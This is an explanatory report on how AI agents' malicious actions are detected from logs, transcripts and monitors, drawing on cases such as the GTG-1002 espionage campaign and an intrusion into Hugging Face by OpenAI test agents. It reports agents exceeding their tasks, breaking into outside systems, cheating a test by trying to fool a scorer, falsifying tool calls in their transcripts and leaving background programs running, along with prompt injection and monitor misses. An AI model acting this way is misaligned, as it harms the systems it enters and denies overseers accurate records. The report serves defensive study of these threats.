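# Detecting Malicious Actions by AI Agents from Routine Logged Commands and Human Review

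## What agents do, what is recorded and who checks it

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an online service. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and some leave them running for hours at a time. The software that runs an agent usually records what the agent does, and the computers and services it uses keep their own records. Detecting malicious actions means finding cases in those records where an agent harmed or broke into something without authorisation. An action can be malicious in this sense whatever the motive, and whether a person ordered it or the agent arrived at it alone.

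An attack can be hard to detect because every command in it may be ordinary. Any software team's logs are full of commands that read files, list folders and copy data, and someone stealing data needs to do much the same things. The problem became pressing in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later described the break-in as an unintended byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

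### The agent loop and its record

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command and report the output. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to everything that came before and sends it all back to the model, which uses the result to produce either an answer or another tool request. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each made up of a request to a tool and the result. The transcript is the record of the whole run, from instructions to final answer.

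Bolin gives an example in which a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The first step leaves three entries:

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | A short summary headed "Adding an architecture diagram for README.md"; the full text in encrypted form |
| Request | Tool: the command line. Command: print the contents of README.md. Also the working folder and an identifying number |
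| Result | The same identifying number, followed by the text of the file |

The encrypted part is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working out what to do. OpenAI's servers can decrypt this text, and the person running Codex sees the summary.

Other records hold much less. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, an organisation that turns on monitoring receives the time of each completed tool call, the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, the size of the request and of the result, and where the permission came from. The record omits the command itself unless somebody turns on a further setting. System logs come from a computer, network or service rather than from the agent's software. A storage service's log might show that a certain account uploaded a file of a certain size at 10:14,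 but not why.

### Four ordinary commands

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a software build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. The agent's log includes four lines that have two possible explanations.

| Log line | In an honest repair | In a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Read a configuration file | Looks for the setting that broke the build | Learns where the company keeps its data |
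| List a storage folder | Checks whether a file that the build needs is missing | Finds out what is there to take |
| Compress a directory | Packs up the failed build's output for an engineer | Packs up customer records |
| Upload the archive to an approved service | Puts it in the team's own account | Puts it in an outsider's account on the same service |

All four are routine commands, meaning they also occur often in legitimate work. To tell whether they are part of a theft, a reviewer has to look at the task, the directory's contents, the upload's destination and the order of the commands. The upload is part of the job if the engineer who set the task asked for the failed output, but it needs explaining if the engineer asked only for a corrected version number. A log line may give the directory's name and size without showing whether it holds error messages or customer records. Similarly,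 the name of an approved service does not identify the owner of the account. The order matters because the upload steals something only by sending out what the earlier commands located and packed. Compressing a directory that the build never touches, just after the agent discovered it, looks more suspicious than compressing one that the build has just written.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that a thief might pick an approved service because machines on the network already send data there, so one more transfer is less likely to stand out. The entry suggests that defenders look for compression followed by an upload to a storage service. That is a sensible way to narrow a search, but it would flag both columns of the table.

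Human intruders exploited this ambiguity well before agents did. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2024), issued guidance with American and allied partners on "living off the land", which means attacking a network with the tools already installed on it so that the activity looks like an administrator's normal work. According to the guidance, default log settings often don't capture enough detail to tell the two apart, and a few malicious events are hard to find in a very large log. CISA's own red teams, which attack organisations with permission in order to test them, use these methods frequently, and the defenders rarely notice. Unlike a human intruder, an agent leaves a transcript that begins with its assigned task. This helps a good deal, provided that the task was honest and the person checking can see it.

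### Who or what was behind it

A reader who knows that the upload was a theft still does not know how it came about. A person may have told the agent to steal. In that case the instruction is in the transcript, though the person may have disguised it as maintenance.

Alternatively, an outsider may have misled the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads and follows as if they came from its user. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which testers planted instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. In the build example, the configuration file could contain such instructions. The engineer's request would then be innocent, but the log would contain the same four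 lines.

The remaining possibility is that the agent overstepped its task without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides this case further. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes liberties in reaching it, for example by hunting for other credentials when its own fail. A mistaken agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by deleting a shared resource it thought was disposable. A misaligned agent pursues a goal of its own. Overeagerness is hard to detect because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile. One of Anthropic's internal cases resembles the build example. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it.

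To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the user's instructions and the text that each tool returned, neither of which appears in a bare list of commands. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, a security vendor's account of cases such as an agent that deleted the entire database of a firm called PocketOS, says it can only guess at the causes because it lacks this information. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before OpenAI came forward, likewise could not name the model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, despite drawing on more than 17,000 logged events. Causes can also combine. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain, so a successful injection may result partly from the hostile text, partly from software that failed to filter it and partly from the agent's own poor judgement.

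Whoever has to stop the upload doesn't need to know why the agent attempted it, since blocking works in every case. The reason matters when deciding what to do afterwards. Closing a customer's account is reasonable if the customer ordered a theft, but useless if the agent misread its task.

### How to score a checker

A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads agents' records and scores or flags them. Four numbers describe how well a monitor or a human reviewer does. Take an invented test with 1,000 transcripts:

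| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- The **detection rate**, or recall, is the share of malicious cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are malicious: 80 of 125, or 64%.
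- The **base rate** is how common malicious cases are before anybody flags anything: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

A monitor's precision falls as malicious cases become rarer, even if its detection rate and false positive rate stay the same.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a monitor approves or blocks actions, show that reducing false positives can increase missed cases. A fast filter looks at each action first, and a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and the second stage reduced it to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real overeager actions, which leaves a detection rate of 83%. With so few cases, a single action changes that rate by about two percentage points. The full system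 missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft, so a detection rate means little without a description of the cases tested. Precision can't be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic gathered the dangerous actions separately and the test does not show how often they occur in ordinary traffic.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the dangerous action but treated something the user had said earlier as permission for more than the user meant. In the build example, the monitor would identify the upload as dangerous but treat "fix the build" as permission for it.

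### Before, during and after

A check before an action runs can prevent the harm. For coding agents, this used to mean a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97% of requests. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked through a coding session in which the experimenters replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very wide even allowing for the experiment's limits: Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live system at risk. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on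 most of its non-enterprise plans, but it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Claude Code does not consult the monitor when an agent reads files or edits those inside its project. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent takes the human's place, but only when the main agent asks to leave its sandbox, the confined space in which it normally works. In the build example, Claude Code would let the agent read the configuration file unchecked, but the monitor would check the upload and have only moments to decide whether to allow the archive out.

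A check **during** a run can raise an alarm partway through. It can take into account a sequence of actions, which a check on one command might not, but some of those actions have already happened by then. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has been extending monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions together, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages someone at any hour, and that person can end the run. Thirty minutes is quick for a human response but far too slow to stop an upload of stolen data that takes seconds, though it may prevent whatever the thief planned to do next.

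A check **afterwards** comes too late to stop anything, but it can draw on more information. An investigator can open the archive, find out who owns the receiving account and read the transcript from the beginning. In May and June 2026, Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second grade separates an agent that obeyed a harmful order from one that went beyond its instructions. Among the flagged sessions that had relied on human approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Such a review needs the instructions as well as the commands, and Ezell and colleagues recommend that the companies that build and run agents keep this information and give it to investigators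 on request.

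## How attacks run by AI agents proceed from step to step

Unlike the agent in the build example, which already had access to everything it might steal, most intruders start with no access. They have to find a way in, keep it open and reach the machine that holds the data before they can compress or upload anything. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, divided this work into seven stages in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. They called the sequence a kill chain, after a military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

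| Stage | What the intruder achieves |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses a target and learns about it |
| Weaponisation | Prepares a means of entry |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target |
| Exploitation | Gets code to run there |
| Installation | Secures a lasting presence |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for sending instructions |
| Actions on objectives | Takes or damages data, or moves on to other machines |

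Each stage depends on the ones before it, so a defender who blocks any stage stops the attempt. Investigators who catch an intruder copying data can also assume that the earlier stages succeeded and look for traces of them. Hutchins and colleagues expected persistent intruders to come back and thought this favoured the defender. New tools take money and time, so intruders reuse old ones, and a defender who has a record of those tools can recognise the next attempt.

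Some stages are much easier to spot than others. Exploiting a flaw in someone's software to run code is abnormal almost by definition. But reconnaissance may involve only reading public web pages, and the last stage consists largely of searching, reading and copying, as in the build example. A multi-stage attack can therefore have a few abnormal moments separated by long stretches of routine commands.

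The kill chain dates from when a person usually had to carry out the attack manually once the command-and-control channel was open. Agents can now do much of that work, though their share has varied widely between cases.

### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign in small pieces

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

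The operators built software that split the operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network, checking whether a credential worked or extracting data, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the attack's progress, determined when to begin the next phase and combined the results, so an instance could do its part without seeing the wider plan. The operators also posed as employees of security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing, which is real work that involves many of the same steps.

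Anyone reading one of these transcripts would probably have seen a plausible request, a plausible reason for it and a competent attempt to carry it out. The assigned task would not have revealed the attack either, because the operators had written it to mislead. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the activity eventually exposed the campaign.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, which follow roughly the same order as the kill chain. People chose the targets. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found and tested weaknesses, collected credentials, and worked out which systems each credential gave access to. It then extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. Claude also kept notes throughout, which let the operators resume after an interruption. Anthropic has evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams.

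MITRE has matched the campaign to 26 entries in its catalogue of attackers' methods. Some of these methods are plainly hostile, such as creating a hidden account to keep access. Many others are things an administrator might do on any day, such as listing files, querying a database, checking a system's configuration or logging in with a valid account.

The human operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, to approve the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and to decide what data to take and keep. Anthropic gives rough times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. By these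 figures, the operator accounted for at most a seventh of the combined time in each example.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests and the pattern of activity. The figure may be somewhat high, because Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude and would find few traces there of work the operators did elsewhere. The operators must have had to do a fair amount of checking, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For instance, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

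### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, whereas the operators of GTG-1002 picked their targets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, where an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no intended contact with other agents. However, the sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, which supplied software packages.

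OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in the spring. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the service, so they did not have to break in to do this. By 26 May, agents relying partly on information from the board had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service, and by 4 July they were using it so heavily that it stopped working.

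OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website. OpenAI had broken the chain at one stage, as Hutchins and colleagues advise, but the agents found another route within about a day. They were soon exchanging messages again too. The rebuild had erased the old notes, but the experimental internal research model that drove most of the intrusion had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet route were open.

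On 9 July, agents took over a test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. They used it as their base for the rest of the campaign. At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 that worked, while *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mentions only two. Because the credentials belonged to users, they let the agents upload material to Hugging Face but not enter its internal systems.

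At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset that an agent had prepared caused one of Hugging Face's servers to return internal information, including credentials for live systems. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers for the first time. The agents then set up a way to keep sending instructions, and they spread to other machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's services. Altogether, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face.

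On 12 July they took private data, including a 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, a hacking test closely related to ExploitGym. Late that evening they joined Hugging Face's internal network, and at 00:50 on 13 July they downloaded source code. They took four private code repositories in all. They also altered one private repository and submitted a draft change. The draft set off an automated process on Hugging Face's systems, but nobody merged it into the main code. Hugging Face shut them out later that day.

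According to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, all with names and files that suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read concerned search queries.

The kill chain fits these events, except that the agents went through it several times. They broke into Artifactory to reach the internet and into the Modal customer's environment to gain a base before breaking into Hugging Face. Hutchins and colleagues allow for this, since an intruder may want a machine only as a stepping stone to others. Such an intrusion is harder for the machine's owner to detect because nothing of value may be missing.

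### One attack, hundreds of transcripts

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each run had its own transcript, so none contained the whole attack.

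The agent that found the credentials also found how to make Hugging Face's server return internal data. Another agent repeated this and posted its version for the rest. An agent that had been working on something else learned of this and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. The agent that first ran commands on a server later coordinated others, which often specialised in one part of the work.

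Some of the agents had only a minor part in the intrusion. In one run that OpenAI describes, an agent listed and read four files of information that other runs had taken from Hugging Face's servers and left in a public dataset. This agent never accessed the servers itself, so a list of its commands would show little more than someone reading public files. In another case, some runs read secret credentials and posted them publicly in encrypted form, and other runs later downloaded and decrypted them.

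This resembles the division of labour in GTG-1002, but there the Chinese group's software hid the plan from the instances of Claude that carried it out. OpenAI's agents made the plan themselves and discussed it on a board that all of them could read. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. An agent's transcript, including its reasoning trace, could therefore reveal much about the wider attack even if the agent's own commands were a small part of it. However, some agents experimented with falsifying the commands in their transcripts.

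Sharing the work also let the attack survive the loss of its leaders. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The eleven coordinators that their analysis ranked as most important were all gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still got into the internal network that evening and took the source code.

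### Cheating on a test

Hugging Face concluded, largely from records of the agents' actions, that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The agents' choice of datasets supported this conclusion. OpenAI also says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended.

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, arrived at a more specific motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so they could fool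 it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so any agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed.

This account should carry more weight than an inference from the stolen files, but Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Still, all three investigations found that the purpose was to cheat, and they differ only over what the agents were looking for.

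The pattern of tasks also supports this. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and such a model tended to look for another way when it could not solve a task honestly. Agents on the board also tended to help their peers, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

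The case shows signs of both overeager and misaligned behaviour, as Anthropic distinguishes them. The agents were pursuing the score OpenAI had set them to achieve, which suggests overeagerness, but they knew the method was forbidden and meant to deceive the scorer. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned. The agents went through much the same stages as a spy would, although they never aimed to damage Hugging Face.

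### An intrusion with no transcript

OpenAI could eventually read the agents' transcripts, and Anthropic could see what its customer had asked Claude to do, but the victim of an attack usually can't see either. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. Sysdig had to interpret it from system records and the intruder's commands.

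The intruder entered through a programming tool exposed to the internet and collected cloud credentials from the machine. Those credentials gave access to a login key for another machine, from which the intruder copied an internal database. This last part took eight sessions and 113 seconds. Clark puts the whole intrusion at under an hour, but the timestamps in the same account span about 69 minutes. The timeline shows no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the first session and the first use of the credentials. Clark suggests the intruder was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during this gap.

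Clark argues that a model was choosing the commands as it went along in the final phase. The intruder guessed at the contents of a database that nothing on the machine identified, and queried a table that does not exist in the application it seemed to expect. The commands included a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do," and they formatted their output in a way that suits a program better than a human reader. Several steps used information that had only just appeared in the results of earlier ones.

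Clark acknowledges that a well-written script could account for some of this, and the argument depends on all the signs appearing together in under two minutes. A model probably composed the commands, but it is less clear how independently it was working. A person could have started or approved each phase without leaving a trace in Sysdig's records, and may well have been working during the long pause.

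Clark also disagrees with part of the kill chain argument. Hutchins and colleagues expected intruders to reuse their tools because new ones were expensive. Clark argues that an agent can easily write new commands for each target, so defenders who look for traces of earlier attacks will recognise fewer of the new ones. That seems right for commands, but the Hugging Face agents did reuse things when it was convenient, passing working tools around on the message board and returning repeatedly to the same outside storage account. OpenAI and Hugging Face each found that account in their investigations, which helped confirm that they were looking at the same intrusion.

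### Speed, scale and the human part

In another case, a person was much more closely involved. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* reports an investigation by the research firm Gambit Security into a lone hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The hacker typed 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. Claude Code ran around 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers.

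| Case | Time | Recorded activity | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Hours of model work between approvals | Thousands of requests at peak, several per second | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Mexican agencies | About three months | 5,317 commands in 34 sessions | One person gave prompts throughout |
| Sysdig's case | 69 minutes, with 113 seconds for the last phase | Eight sessions in the last phase | Unknown |
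| Hugging Face | Four and a half days | About 17,600 recovered actions | Started the tests, but did not direct the attack |

The activity counts give some idea of pace, but they aren't directly comparable. One request to a model can lead to several commands or to none, and Hugging Face's figure covers only the actions it could recover. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents carried out 3,779 of those recovered actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

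On the busiest day, the agents averaged only about five actions a minute. A few fast typists could match that rate, but they would struggle to pursue hundreds of lines of enquiry at once, share every discovery within minutes and work through a weekend without sleep. On 10 July, the quiet day, the agents were mostly looking for credentials and requesting access to datasets, and had not yet obtained anything from Hugging Face's systems. They were already inside those systems by the time activity peaked.

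The time defenders have to intervene varies just as much. After the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers, defenders had several hours before the agents gained administrative access across the clusters. OpenAI's 30-minute target for notifying staff would leave time to act in a case like that, but not in the Sysdig theft, which took 113 seconds. An alarm during the long pause before the theft would have given defenders a much better chance to intervene.

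Human involvement doesn't follow a simple trend over time. The lone hacker in Mexico was still typing prompts months after GTG-1002 had reduced its operators' role to brief approvals. An attacker may prefer to stay involved, since a person can catch results the AI made up and decide which risks are worth taking. The Hugging Face agents had no person to do this, and partly compensated by checking one another's discoveries. One agent reproduced the first successful theft of internal data before hundreds of others turned to the attack.

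### How often this happens

The best-documented cases are also among the most unusual. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It includes 5 attacks from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026.

The list classes most of the attacks, 197 of 289, as cases in which AI assisted a human attacker, a broad category that includes scams with cloned voices and faked video calls. In 67 the AI was semi-autonomous, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. Together, these last two groups grew from none of the 27 attacks in 2024 to 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise described attackers in May as moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale.

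The evidence for these attacks is uneven. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 of its 289 cases as confirmed, meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator said the attackers used AI and had evidence for it. Another 110 rest on a credible inference from what the attackers left behind, much as Sysdig's case does, and 33 are only suspected. Of the 289 cases, 201 have only one independent publisher.

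The list includes only attacks that people noticed and published, as its compilers point out. Some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI, or from companies becoming more willing to report it. The actual number of attacks could be much higher. An intrusion made up mostly of routine commands is among the least likely to be noticed, and even if the victim notices it, the system logs may not show that an agent was responsible.

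## What the records show, what they omit and whether they can be trusted

An organisation that suspects an agent can usually check several records, each written by different software and covering a different part of what happened. The table compares five kinds of record, using the four commands from the build example: read, list, compress and upload.

| Record | Who writes it | What it holds on the four commands | What it leaves out |
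|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The software that runs the agent | The engineer's request, the commands and the text they returned, in order | Whatever a program did without reporting back to the agent |
| Processes on the machine | The operating system or a security sensor | The programs that ran, the account they ran under and often the files they opened | The engineer's request and the agent's reasons |
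| Network traffic | A firewall or gateway | The time, size and destination of the upload, and the request to list the folder | The reading and compressing, which happen on the machine, and usually the encrypted contents of the upload |
| Identity and cloud services | The login system and the storage provider | The credential behind the listing and the upload, and the account that received the archive | Work on the local machine, and who was really using the credential |
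| Shared services | The service itself, such as a package store | Nothing, unless the build fetched a package or the archive passed through the service | The purpose of a request |

The transcript is the fullest of these, but it covers only what passes between the model and its tools. If an agent starts a script, the transcript shows the launch and whatever the script prints, but the script may keep working without anything more appearing there. In one case found by Wijk and colleagues, an agent started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript broke off.

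Process records fill part of this gap. They could show that the compression program opened a folder of customer files even if the transcript contains only a vague folder name.

Network records are most useful for the upload, if the traffic takes a direct route. OpenAI's agents sent many of their internet requests through Artifactory, the package service they shared, so a record from the edge of the network would list Artifactory as the source.

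A missing entry in cloud records can be a clue. In the theft, the archive goes to an outsider's account, and the storage provider records the upload there. The company's own storage log would contain the folder listing but no upload. If network records also include a large upload to the same service, an investigator would have good reason to ask where the archive went, though the company may need the provider's help to find out.

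A shared service can hold evidence that nobody thinks to look for. The relevant part of Artifactory held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Around 1.2 million were pieces of the agents' messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary package use.

The alerts OpenAI describes came from outside the transcripts. On 27 June, a security tool reported that something was probing the research network for open connections. On 5 July, after Artifactory had failed, staff investigating an alert found unauthorised accounts on it. On 19 July, a tool flagged unusual calls to identity services from Artifactory's accounts, which led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later. OpenAI has since begun adding sensors to individual machines and introducing a common minimum level of identity and network monitoring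 across its research systems.

### Which agent, and for whom

Attribution means establishing which agent took an action and on whose behalf. An account name in a log identifies the agent only if no other agent uses that account. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research runs used the same Artifactory login, so a note left there would carry the same account name whichever agent had written it. Investigators could still try to narrow the search by time or network address. The shared login made attribution harder even though OpenAI had designed the environment's network controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution" of what its models did.

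OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs on 5 and 6 July. But on 9 July the rebuilt service issued agents anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Agents also created their own identities, and responders later deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

The names that agents used among themselves were not much better for identifying them. The agent that founded the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and a later agent with the same task took a very similar name. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" meant a stage in a project. To find out who had written a message, they had to search the transcripts for the action that produced it.

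Hugging Face had a different problem, because the agents used credentials that belonged to its real users. A login record would name the user whose credential an agent had found. One agent chose a stolen credential because the account looked well established and so seemed more likely to get access to a dataset.

It was also hard to tell who an agent was working for. Each run began with a task from OpenAI, but agents on the board took assignments from one another and often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the same coordinator. A log that named only the person who launched the run would not show any of these assignments between agents.

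The obvious remedy is to give every agent its own credential and to record which run used it and who requested that run. In the build example, the storage log could then link the upload to one repair job and one engineer, instead of an account that every automated build uses. This works only while other agents can't get hold of the credential.

### What Microsoft Defender records

Some commercial products now offer identities of this kind. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes what Defender, Microsoft's security product for organisations, recorded about agents in November 2026. Each agent that a company manages through Microsoft's control system gets its own entry in the company directory, with named owners, a log of sign-ins and a risk score. For custom agents built in Copilot Studio, Defender can inspect every tool call before it runs and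 block it. An administrator can also turn on collection of excerpts from users' prompts, and Microsoft says it removes sensitive information from these excerpts.

Agents on an employee's own computer are harder to tell apart from the employee. As Microsoft points out, they run with the user's privileges, so a process record may show the employee's account next to a command that the agent chose. Defender can avoid this problem by connecting to the agent's software, if the maker allows it. According to pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, the connection supplies the prompt, the planned tool call and its output. Without it, Defender can still observe what happens on the computer, but later and with less context.

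Microsoft says Defender can discover more than 20 local agents, but it can inspect only a few this closely. The closer inspection started with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and Scalzi lists four agents, including OpenAI's Codex. This inspection was still available only in a test version of Defender. For an agent without a suitable connection, Defender can examine network requests instead, which would cover the upload in the build example but not the compression before it.

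Coverage of cloud agents also has gaps. In a guide to the settings, Trent notes that the real-time protection applies only to tool calls that pass through Microsoft's connection service or through tools that the company has registered. Microsoft's own assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, leave their records in a separate system. Much of this also depends on licences and optional settings, so a company with Defender can find after an incident that nobody had turned on the log it needs.

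### How complete the transcripts were

OpenAI had much fuller records of its own agents, but needed several attempts to assemble them. The first set that Wijk and colleagues worked with contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later took around 300 message board posts that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face and looked for their writers in this set. It found the writers of only 25% of the posts, so the search for known signs had missed most of the attack.

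For the final visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the July tests that mentioned the location of the main board. Some of these 1,196 transcripts were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300.

To test this collection, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had AI agents search for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, they found only the likely author or an agent whose program had sent the message. They could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only slightly over 90% of it.

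The figures differ because most of the transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done. Some ended early, and others lost a section when the agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, reset to an earlier state. A reset erased recent events from both the transcript and the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Using a separate method, Wijk and colleagues estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

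These are good results for such a chaotic event, but with a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%. Both the selection rule and the test start from the board, so neither would reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services, although Wijk and colleagues believe this was a small minority of the traffic.

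The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only an approximate start and end for each run. When hundreds of agents work at once, an investigator needs these times to work out who learned what from whom. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance after asking the computer for the date. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved, among other tests, and found it quite accurate in most cases.

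### Falsified tool calls

An investigator can allow for a known gap but may not notice a false entry. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the record did not match what had happened. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to recognise. The agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they had imagined. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in some kind of tampering, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, none gave deceiving people as the reason.

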